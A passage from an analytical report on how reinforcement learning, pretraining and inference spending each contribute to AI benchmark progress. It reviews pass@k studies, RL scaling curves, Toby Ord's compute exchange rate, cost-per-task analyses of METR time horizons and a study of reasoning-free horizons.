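| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points |

RL added about the same number of points to every model. At 160 billion tokens, the larger size alone added 9.2 points and RL alone added 4.7. Together they added 15.0, only 1.1 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

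The apparent conflict with the chess result may come from the pretraining data, since the chess models saw only chess, while EvoLM's models saw general educational text. When Qi and colleagues instead varied the amount of mathematical text, the gain from RL depended strongly on it. Without any mathematical text, RL could leave a model worse than fine-tuning alone, and the gain tended to grow as they added more. How much a base model contributes to later RL may therefore depend less on its total training than on how much of that training was relevant.

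*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* tests how the effect of RL depends on the difficulty of the training problems, using synthetic arithmetic word problems whose difficulty is set by the number of operations. The researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained copies of it with RL on easier or harder problems, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised single-attempt accuracy but left pass@128 unchanged. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for RL on them to have much effect.

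GRPO, the training method most of these experiments use, explains why difficulty matters so much. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In one case from the synthetic experiments, nearly all of the gain came from the interaction between pretraining and RL. The researchers varied how often pretraining included problems set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo. With almost no exposure, RL on that context failed to generalise. With exposure of 1% or more, RL did generalise, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. That gain can't be meaningfully divided between pretraining and RL.

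All these experiments vary the number of attempts, but they don't test each model at a range of thinking lengths, so the third dimension of the ideal grid is still largely missing.

### More ability or more reliability

If RL only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, the base model should catch up when both get enough attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 6% and the RL model 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model reaches 93% and the RL model stays at 50%. This matters to forecasters because, if the base model limits what RL can achieve, continued progress needs better pretraining.

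Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without teaching them new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of attempts.

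A wrong chain of reasoning can end in the right number by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. This is good evidence that luck isn't the main explanation for the correct answers on GSM8K, but six AIME problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

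*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) repeated the comparison for one pair of 32-billion-parameter base and RL models, using another language model to judge the reasoning. When both the reasoning and the answer had to be correct, the RL model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

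RL can improve reasoning even though the grader looks only at answers, because sound reasoning is more likely to produce a right answer. Suppose 30% of a model's chains are sound, sound chains give the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty ones do so 20% of the time. The average score is then 0.41, so sound chains score 0.49 above it on average and faulty ones 0.21 below. Training therefore makes sound chains more common, but this doesn't require the model to learn any reasoning it never produced before.

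The judge had only 8 billion parameters. If it accepted faulty chains of reasoning, the base model would benefit more, since it produces more of them. If it rejected valid but badly written reasoning, that would favour the RL model, whose answers are tidier. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judgements by hand, but their result is still more sensitive to the judge's errors than the original finding is to lucky guesses.

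Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves in programming as in mathematics, and programming tests leave less room for lucky answers. The evidence that RL can add ability comes mainly from tasks where the base model does badly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model trained with RL in stages completely solved one family of synthetic programming puzzles. It also describes ProRL, a long RL run that expanded what a model could solve on letter-based puzzles that the base model handled poorly.

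### The evidence from 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the same RL method can lower or raise pass@1024. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, accuracy on single attempts rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, the Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

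Smaller studies also disagree, and they have less evidence than their conclusions suggest. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL lowered Qwen3-14B's pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 and concludes that RL does not expand ability. Those figures match 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, as one year's AIME does, the model solved only one fewer problem after RL.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reach the opposite conclusion for agents that use a search tool. They trained an agent on 200 problems, then gave it 64 attempts at each test problem. On 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, the agent solved 5 questions after RL that it hadn't solved before, and failed 1 that it had. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the searches being sequential, but the counts were the same on 100 questions where the two searches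 were independent. If RL had no effect on which problems the agent could solve, a combined split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. The combined result is moderate evidence that RL helped, but the equal counts provide no evidence that it helped more on sequential tasks.

*KARL* (2026) describes search agents trained from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of RL, one attempt by the trained agent matched the best of eight by the original, and the best of two beat the best of sixteen. *KARL* presents this as evidence of learning beyond what the base model knew. But greater reliability would produce the same pattern, because if one attempt by the trained agent is as likely to succeed as eight by the original on every problem, then two are as likely to succeed as sixteen.

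Base models can already solve many of the problems that RL appears to teach them to solve, if they are given several attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and its average success rate on single attempts was 23.5%.

### What a thousand attempts can show

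A success within 1,024 attempts proves that the base model can produce the answer, provided the checker is sound. A run of failures is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will still fail 64 times in a row about half the time. Even 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

Results at a large k depend mostly on problems with success rates near 1/k. If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its pass@1024 jumps from about 10% to almost 100%. This looks like a new ability, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can widen or narrow coverage at a given number of attempts just by changing how often the model uses the strategies it already has.

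They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question before and after RL. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. The base model may still use these strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in so few samples. The chess experiments avoid this problem because researchers can estimate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often moved correct moves with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often.

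The distinction between ability and reliability matters less on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 0.6% of its attempts, while one that does so 99% of the time finishes 37%. With 1,000 steps, the first model would practically never finish, however many attempts it had. RL that only made individual steps more reliable would then look like a new ability in a test of whole tasks.

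RL can also get help from outside the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that adds a little guidance from a teacher on problems where every attempt fails, so that some attempts succeed and RL can reinforce them. The method raised pass@256 more consistently than plain RL. Part of that gain comes from the teacher, so crediting all of it to RL compute would overstate what more of the same RL could do.

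### RL scaling curves

A forecaster also needs to know how the gain grows with the amount of RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question and fitted an S-shaped curve to each training run:

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a tenth of C_mid gives 9% of the total gain, C_mid gives 50%, ten times C_mid gives 91%, and a hundred times gives 99%. Someone who saw only the middle of this curve and extended it as a straight line would greatly overestimate the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute.

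In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of RL on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. That is impressive, but the prediction covers only one doubling of compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

The ceiling depended on details unrelated to the amount of compute. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. It also depended on the base model and the token limit. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using a sixth of the RL compute. Increasing the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. An RL scaling curve therefore describes RL for one base model, one training recipe and one inference budget.

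*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how to divide RL compute between problems and attempts, and finds that results depend on both total compute and how well the base model suits the training problems. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly, but when training continued to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off like the S-curve. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from a good fit to past data whether a ceiling is near. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

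### Ord's exchange rate

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the slopes of two OpenAI charts, which show o1's performance against RL compute and against inference compute. The inference slope is about twice as steep, so a gain that takes N times the inference compute would take about N² times the RL compute. For example, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart that runs from early o1 to o3 fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

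Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute, and earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step with inference takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Matching it with RL would take the square of that, a millionfold increase in RL compute. In October 2025, Ord expected that perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL would be cheap, and that inference would then be the main form of compute scaling left.

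Measured in log-odds instead of percentage points, the RL chart rises by about 1.4 units and the inference chart by about 2.8, so the ratio between them is still two. The comparison with pretraining is much more sensitive to error, because it combines two rough estimates and uses one as an exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference instead of twice as many, the millionfold increase would shrink to about 32,000-fold.

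Growing answer length may explain part of the poor return on RL. DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero shows answers growing from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps, which alone could halve the slope. A developer could limit answer length and run more steps with the same compute, but would lose any benefit from the longer answers.

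Ord also suggested that RL scales poorly because it extracts less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as pretraining does. A constant disadvantage would shift the curve to the right without making it flatter. The disadvantage would explain a lower slope only if it grew during training, as it does when answers get longer.

The most serious problem is that the inference slope comes from a model already trained with RL. Ord's rule implies that 100 times more inference could replace 10,000 times more RL, but a model with 10,000 times less RL might not be able to use the extra tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing RL with heavy sampling from a small base model and found no consistent gain on AIME. If RL raises the level at which the inference curve flattens, no fixed rule can convert RL compute into inference compute.

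The charts also show results on a single mathematics exam, using OpenAI's methods from 2024 and early 2025. Khatri and colleagues found that different RL recipes reach different ceilings, so later recipes may have done better. Models have improved a great deal since Ord wrote, but OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures needed to test the rule.

### What developers disclose and what outsiders can infer

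Even for DeepSeek, one of the more open developers, estimates of RL's share of compute differ widely. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. Epoch AI estimated about 20% for R1, counting operations instead of GPU-hours. The models are not identical, but the different units make the gap harder to explain. RL's share should be larger in GPU-hours, because GPUs usually perform fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they train on it.

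Information on RL compute in closed models consists mostly of ratios between one model and the next. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3, and a similar one from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These ratios don't show how RL compute compares with pretraining compute, since a tenfold increase could take RL from 0.1% of pretraining compute to 1%, or from 10% to 100%. xAI's chart for Grok 4, which suggested that RL had caught up with pretraining, is more informative because it shows compute for both on one scale. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Meta on its Muse Spark model, in which training scores rose with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This relationship doesn't show how much compute the steps used.

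The most useful disclosure would be scores for the same base model after different amounts of RL, with the token limit held fixed. Khatri and colleagues published something close to this for their 8-billion-parameter model. A developer could publish these scores for a commercial model without revealing the absolute amount of compute, since relative amounts are enough to calculate the slope.

Without such data, a score can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of RL, because under the chess law a better base model and more RL can produce the same score. Knowing how many chips a company used, and for how long, limits the estimate of total training compute but doesn't show how it was split between pretraining and RL. If a developer confirms that two releases share a base model, comparing them at matched budgets measures the combined effect of everything that changed after pretraining,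 including fine-tuning and distillation as well as RL. An unchanged price, speed and training data cutoff make a shared base model more plausible but don't prove it.

Repeated sampling can also help separate the two effects. In the chess experiments, RL mainly raised accuracy on single attempts, while more pretraining also raised pass@16. If a new release is much better with one attempt but no better with many, this is consistent with additional RL on a similar base. If it is better at both, the cause could be pretraining, distillation or RL on problems at the edge of the old model's ability, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

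## Estimating how much of the trend over time comes from higher spending per task

Forecasters usually extend a trend across many model releases, and compute per task has grown over the same period. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), estimates that over the seven years starting with GPT-2, parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 400-million-fold increase in inference compute per task, or somewhat less, because many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. Over the same seven years, the time horizon for software tasks grew several thousand-fold, from a few seconds to a few hours.

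The extra compute may have produced much of that progress, or it may be what longer tasks require. To find out, analysts hold some measure of inference constant across the years and see how much progress remains. The simplest option is to fix the number of tokens. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, to keep results comparable over time, but it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. A token from one model can also cost many times as much as a token from another.

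Other researchers have held constant the price of running a benchmark, the AI's cost as a share of a human's, or the amount of written reasoning (set to zero). They estimate that anywhere from almost none to about half of the progress depends on the quantity they held constant.

### Holding the price of a benchmark constant

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the token price from its cheapest provider. Prices come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, and token counts and benchmark scores come from Epoch AI. A model whose price changed appears again at its new price, so the data for GPQA Diamond contain 138 points from 93 models. The data for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, contain only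 21 points from 19 models.

They then fitted two regressions to each benchmark:

log-odds of score = a + b × years

log-odds of score = a′ + c × years + d × log(benchmark price)

b is the yearly rate of progress among models as developers released them, and c is the rate among models that cost the same to run. If c is much smaller than b, much of the progress came with higher prices. The main sample leaves out any model that was worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

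| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly gain in log-odds | Yearly gain at constant price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

On GPQA Diamond, a gain of 1.30 raises a score from 50% to 79% in a year, while a gain of 0.68 raises it to 66%. The reduction on SWE-bench Verified is too uncertain to rely on, because the two rates differ by 0.21 and their standard errors are 0.57 and 0.33.

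It would be easy to conclude from the table that spending matters a lot for science questions and little for mathematics, but the coefficients on price suggest otherwise. In regressions of this kind, the two yearly rates are related by

b − c = d × g

where g is the yearly growth of the logarithm of price within the sample. The published results are consistent with each other if d is the gain per tenfold increase in price. On GPQA Diamond d is 0.57, so g is 0.62 / 0.57, or about 1.09 orders of magnitude, which means that prices in the sample rose about twelvefold a year. On AIME d is 1.5, nearly three times as large, but prices in the sample didn't quite double each year. AIME scores therefore depended more on spending than GPQA scores did, and the reduction is small because spending grew slowly.

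Gundlach and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AIME and SWE-bench Verified gained more from RL, which doesn't directly raise inference costs. That may be part of it, but it doesn't easily fit the large price coefficient on AIME or Ord's comparison of two Claude models, in which longer thinking accounted for 92% of the gain on AIME. Falling prices could reconcile these results. Longer thinking makes a new model more expensive to run than its predecessor, but cheaper models catch up over the following months. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match what a $1.00 model had scored about three months earlier.

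The reduction disappears in the smallest sample, which contains only the seven models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond. Their scores rose by 1.00 a year whether or not the regression controlled for price. This is only weak evidence that spending didn't matter, because a model enters the sample only by beating every earlier one. Scores therefore have to rise over time, and the date alone explains 97% of the variation, leaving little for price to explain. The sample also contains no cheaper models from the same months for comparison. Samples this small are unreliable too. Among the five record-setters on AIME, controlling for price raises the yearly rate from 2.5 to 3.3, which would mean that spending more lowered the scores.

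Gundlach and colleagues report that record scores on GPQA Diamond rose 48% faster than price-adjusted scores in the main sample. The two rates, 1.00 and 0.68, differ in both the sample used and whether they control for price. The gap between them implies that price accounts for about a third of the progress, instead of half.

### What a constant price leaves out

At a constant price, compute still grows as hardware gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. With the price coefficient of 0.57, this extra compute adds about 0.09 a year to scores on GPQA Diamond. Holding compute constant instead of price would therefore lower the yearly gain from 0.68 to about 0.59.

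Prices also include profit. On AIME, the price of reaching a given score fell 11.7-fold a year in the main sample but 4.7-fold among its open-weight models, which any company can host and sell. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to competition. If a developer halves its profit margin, capability at a constant price appears to improve even though the model hasn't changed.

Model size causes an error in the opposite direction. A larger pretrained model costs more per token, so controlling for price removes some of the gain from pretraining along with the gain from longer thinking. The 48% on GPQA Diamond is therefore the share associated with more expensive inference of any kind. Causation can also run from score to price, because developers can charge more for a better model.

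In the main sample of the same data, the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year, and it fell much faster for high scores (31-fold) than for low ones (1.7-fold). Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI used a similar estimate for the fall in price, 5- to 10-fold a year, in its reply to Ord. If an AI can first do a task for $50,000, a 10-fold yearly fall would bring the cost down to $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that the fall may be partly an artefact of benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

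### More spending or larger tasks

Spending per task can rise because the same tasks cost more or because the tasks are larger. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that only the first should count as inference scaling. Suppose a software engineer costs $120 an hour. An older model completes one-hour tasks for $3 each, and its successor completes four-hour tasks for $12 each. Spending per task has quadrupled, but the ratio of the AI's cost to the human's is 2.5% in both cases. If the successor had cost $12 on a one-hour task, the ratio would have risen to 10%.

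For most work, the cost ratio must stop growing somewhere near 100%, where a human becomes cheaper, but task size can keep growing at a constant ratio without reaching that limit. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from growth in task size at a constant ratio, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The argument assumes that a model's costs rise roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, after which each further increase in length costs much more. Greenblatt illustrated this expected pattern with invented data, so it still needed testing.

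AISI has since plotted the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task against the time a human needs. The plot covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. Tasks that take humans longer tend to need more tokens, though the number varies a lot around the trend, and AISI considers human time a useful predictor of the compute needed to see a success.

It is less clear whether tokens rise in proportion to human time. According to The Decoder's report on the AISI result, no model solved The Last Ones, a cyber range that takes a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. At that rate, a one-week (40-hour) task would need 60 million tokens, but the report puts it at billions, well over ten times as many. The plot can also understate the tokens that long tasks need, because it includes only tasks that some agent solved, and agents tend to fail on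 the long tasks that need the most tokens.

Human time predicts token use much less well over a narrow range of lengths. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026)

 compares agents' token use with experts' estimates of how long the problems in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer. The rank correlation in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* is 0.32 (Kendall's tau), which means that the problem with the longer estimate also used more tokens in about two-thirds of pairs, ignoring ties. About 11% of the problems rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. This doesn't contradict AISI's plot, which shows the fewest tokens needed instead of typical use and covers a wider range of task lengths. But it does mean that a cost ratio is more meaningful as an average over many tasks than as a prediction for one.

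### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

Ord defines an AI's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the time a human would take to do the same task. To get this figure, Ord used a METR chart that shows the time horizon each model reaches as its budget per task grows. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending because METR runs models until their performance has clearly levelled off, and sometimes far beyond that point.

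Each curve on the chart has a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than the budget. Ord places the "saturation point" where the curve's slope on log-log axes has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At that point, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near the top of their curves, at $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that the METR trend came partly from unsustainable growth in inference compute.

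Ord acknowledged the weaknesses of this evidence. The chart included only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from o1's prices, which may have made them look several times too expensive. Ord also compared hourly costs with time horizons rather than release dates, so the analysis didn't directly measure a trend over time.

*METR Time Horizons* points out that if recent progress has come mainly from inference scaling, growth should soon return to its pre-2024 rate.

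### The reanalysis of METR's data

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data on individual attempts reached the opposite conclusion. It took each model's successful attempts at tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon, and divided the inference cost of each attempt by the human cost. The median ratio for current frontier models was roughly 3%, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's rate of $120 an hour for a human engineer, and it showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The reanalysis was linked by its author in the comments on *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, the Redwood Research blog's version of Greenblatt's essay.

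The author also tested what would happen if companies refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. For a task of a given length,

P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost below the cap, given success)

The affordable time horizon is the length of the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months at all four settings tested, which ranged from no cap to a cap of 1/32 of the human cost. That is 3.6 to 4.0 doublings a year, so the choice of cap changed the rate of progress by at most about 9%.

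The tightest cap, 1/32 or about 3%, was close to the typical cost ratio, so it was a real constraint. It shortened each model's horizon but hardly affected how fast horizons grew from one model to the next. But some models had no measurable horizon under the tightest caps, so the trends under those caps are based on fewer, cheaper models.

An earlier estimate by METR researcher David Rein is consistent with this. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded in September 2025, he said that running a model up to METR's limit of about 8 million tokens cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert to do the longer tasks. He expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using inference compute.

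### Why dividing a budget by a time horizon overstates the cost

Much of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic. The budget on METR's chart is the most a model may spend on any one task, and an attempt that needs more counts as a failure. The time horizon at that budget comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures on tasks of every length. A model with a 1.6-hour horizon also succeeds on some four-hour tasks, and its fitted horizon would be shorter without those successes. The model therefore needs a budget large enough for the four-hour tasks to reach its full horizon.

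Suppose a model costs $2 per hour of human work at every task length, so a four-hour task costs $8. Reaching the 1.6-hour horizon requires a budget of $8, and dividing $8 by 1.6 gives $5 an hour, two and a half times the true cost. Costs also vary between tasks of the same length. If some of the four-hour successes cost three times as much as usual, the budget has to be $24, and the calculated cost rises to $15 an hour even though the model's actual spending hasn't changed.

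In the METR data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. The reanalysis found that this method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies sevenfold between models, it can create a trend or hide one.

The budget still matters to someone who has to set a spending limit before knowing how a task will go. But whether AI labour is becoming less competitive depends on the average cost of the work, which the budget doesn't measure.

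### Ord's reply and the limits of the 3% figure

Ord replied to the distinction between larger tasks and more spending in February 2026, in the comments on Greenblatt's essay. The reanalysis had not yet appeared, so Ord didn't address the 3% figure. Ord agreed that there was probably a harmless and a problematic kind of inference scaling, but wasn't sure that Greenblatt had separated them correctly. In the early part of some curves on METR's chart, the horizon grows much faster than proportionally, as roughly the fifth power of spending. Ord also noted that newer models aren't always cheaper. The curves for several OpenAI models cross, and o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets.

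Ord added that sweet spots and saturation points can become more expensive per hour even when a new model beats the old one at every budget. This is true of saturation points but not of sweet spots, because a model that is cheaper at every task length is also cheaper at the length where the old model had its lowest hourly cost.

Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when an evaluator cuts an agent off early, not the best the agent could do with a small budget. GPT-5, for example, often did not submit its answer until its budget had almost run out. Ord accepted this point. It weakens any conclusion drawn from the left-hand side of the chart, including Ord's observation about the fifth power.

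The reanalysis's 3% figure covers only successful attempts, and about half of all attempts fail at the 50% time horizon. If failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success is 6% of the human cost, plus the cost of identifying which attempts failed. Including failures raised the ratios, particularly for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend. The token prices were also approximate, because METR's data didn't separate input tokens from output tokens, which usually cost more.

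The ratio also counts only tokens. In METR's test on speeding up the training of a small language model, experiments accounted for around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs (METR, 2026). METR thinks its setup ran more experiments than necessary, but the ratio would have missed most of the spending in those runs.

Using a single cost ratio also assumes that humans and AIs get similar returns from additional spending. METR (2026) shows that the ratio is the same at every score only if the human and AI curves have the same shape and differ by a constant factor in cost. The curves have different shapes on open-ended problems. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), coding agents working on programming contest problems stopped improving much within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving and overtook them within days. So for any one model, the cost ratio must eventually rise as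 the work gets harder. The reanalysis shows that new models have so far arrived quickly enough to keep the ratio low at the time horizon.

On METR's software tasks, the reanalysis is better evidence than Ord's chart because it uses the cost of individual attempts and includes more models. It still implies fast growth in spending per task. If the cost ratio stays constant while the time horizon doubles every three months, the cost of a task at the horizon rises 16-fold in a year.

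### Holding written reasoning at zero

In a June 2026 study, Ward and colleagues used prompts and strict answer formats to stop models from writing out any chain of thought before answering. The questions came from 43 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming, general knowledge and tool use, and each had a measured or estimated time for a human to answer it. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of that time and found the time at which the curve crossed 50%, as METR does. They also measured difficulty by counting the reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used on each question.

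GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes without written reasoning, equivalent to about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. Time horizons without written reasoning grew about as fast as METR's, which allow reasoning, until GPT-4, and more slowly afterwards. Ward and colleagues infer that most capability gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning in text. Reasoning accounts for nearly all of the gain measured in minutes, because horizons with reasoning are now hours long, but only about half of the gain measured in doublings.

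The uncertainty is large. Ward and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times on resampled benchmarks, questions and attempts. Across the resulting 95% interval for the doubling time, written reasoning accounts for between none and almost three-quarters of the doublings.

Readers of the study questioned the human times, many of which Claude estimated. With only the measured times, the doubling time barely changes, from 373 days to 349, but the upper end of the interval rises from 691 days to 1,883. One reader pointed out that the horizon moved from about 0.9 to 3 minutes between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, so questions in that range have the most influence on the result. The same reader roughly estimated that a single benchmark about sabotage in computer code had more than twice the influence of any other. Still, the trend was fairly stable in the study's own checks. It persisted when any single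 model was left out, and doubling times in individual subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days.

Older models need more careful prompting than current ones. If the prompts made the early models look worse than they were, the true trend is slower than the estimate. Some questions also test factual recall, so a larger model can gain minutes on this scale by knowing more, without reasoning better.

Inference compute can also vary when models answer without written reasoning, because a model with more active parameters uses more compute on each token. Progress on this measure can therefore still come from models that are more expensive to run. Developers also now train their models to reason in text before they answer, so a test that forbids this measures the models under conditions in which few people use them.

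### Why the estimates differ

The three methods allow different things to grow while they hold inference constant.

| Held constant | What can still grow | Share of progress that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running the benchmark | Compute per dollar | 15% to 48% of the gain in log-odds |
| Cap on the AI's cost as a share of the human cost | Spending per task, in line with task length | At most about 9% of doublings |
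| Written reasoning, at zero | Model size and compute per token | About half of doublings, with a range from none to three-quarters |

The earlier example of two models can produce all of these answers. The old model completes one-hour tasks for $3, and the new one completes four-hour tasks for $12, so the time horizon doubled twice. If the new model's costs are proportional to task length, it can do only one-hour tasks at a constant price of $3 per task, so all of the progress depends on higher spending. At a constant cost ratio of 2.5%, the new model keeps its four-hour horizon, so none of the progress depends on higher spending. If the horizon without written reasoning went from two minutes to four, which is one doubling, half of the progress depends on reasoning in text.

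The methods also treat the interaction between models and budgets differently. Newer models may be better at using long chains of thought. A test with no written reasoning doesn't measure this ability, so the whole interaction counts towards reasoning. A cap that grows with task length leaves room to reason, so most of the interaction counts towards the model. The price regression has no interaction term, so a tenfold increase in price adds the same amount to the log-odds for every model.

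Greenblatt's distinction can't explain the result on GPQA Diamond. The questions are the same every year, so the cost of having a human answer them hasn't grown, and the twelvefold yearly rise in the price of running the benchmark raised the ratio of AI cost to human cost just as much. But that ratio started very low. The median price for models in Gundlach and colleagues' main sample was $0.08 for the entire benchmark, which an expert paid $120 an hour earns in about two and a half seconds.

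## What an evaluation report has to disclose

Many past attributions rest on approximations that analysts made because data was missing. Ord had to extend a curve to token counts that nobody had tested, and the reanalysis of METR's data used approximate prices because the data didn't separate input from output tokens. McFadyen and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared their budgets with the usual ones, because evaluators state limits in tokens, turns or hours. For two software benchmarks, they had to work out how many tokens their own runs had used by the time each published limit would have stopped them. They found that the usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro was anywhere from 473,000 to 16 million tokens.

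Even a token limit can be ambiguous. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. The two are almost the same for a single answer to a short question. But an agent rereads its history before each step, so its input can be a hundred times its output.

### What any evaluator can report

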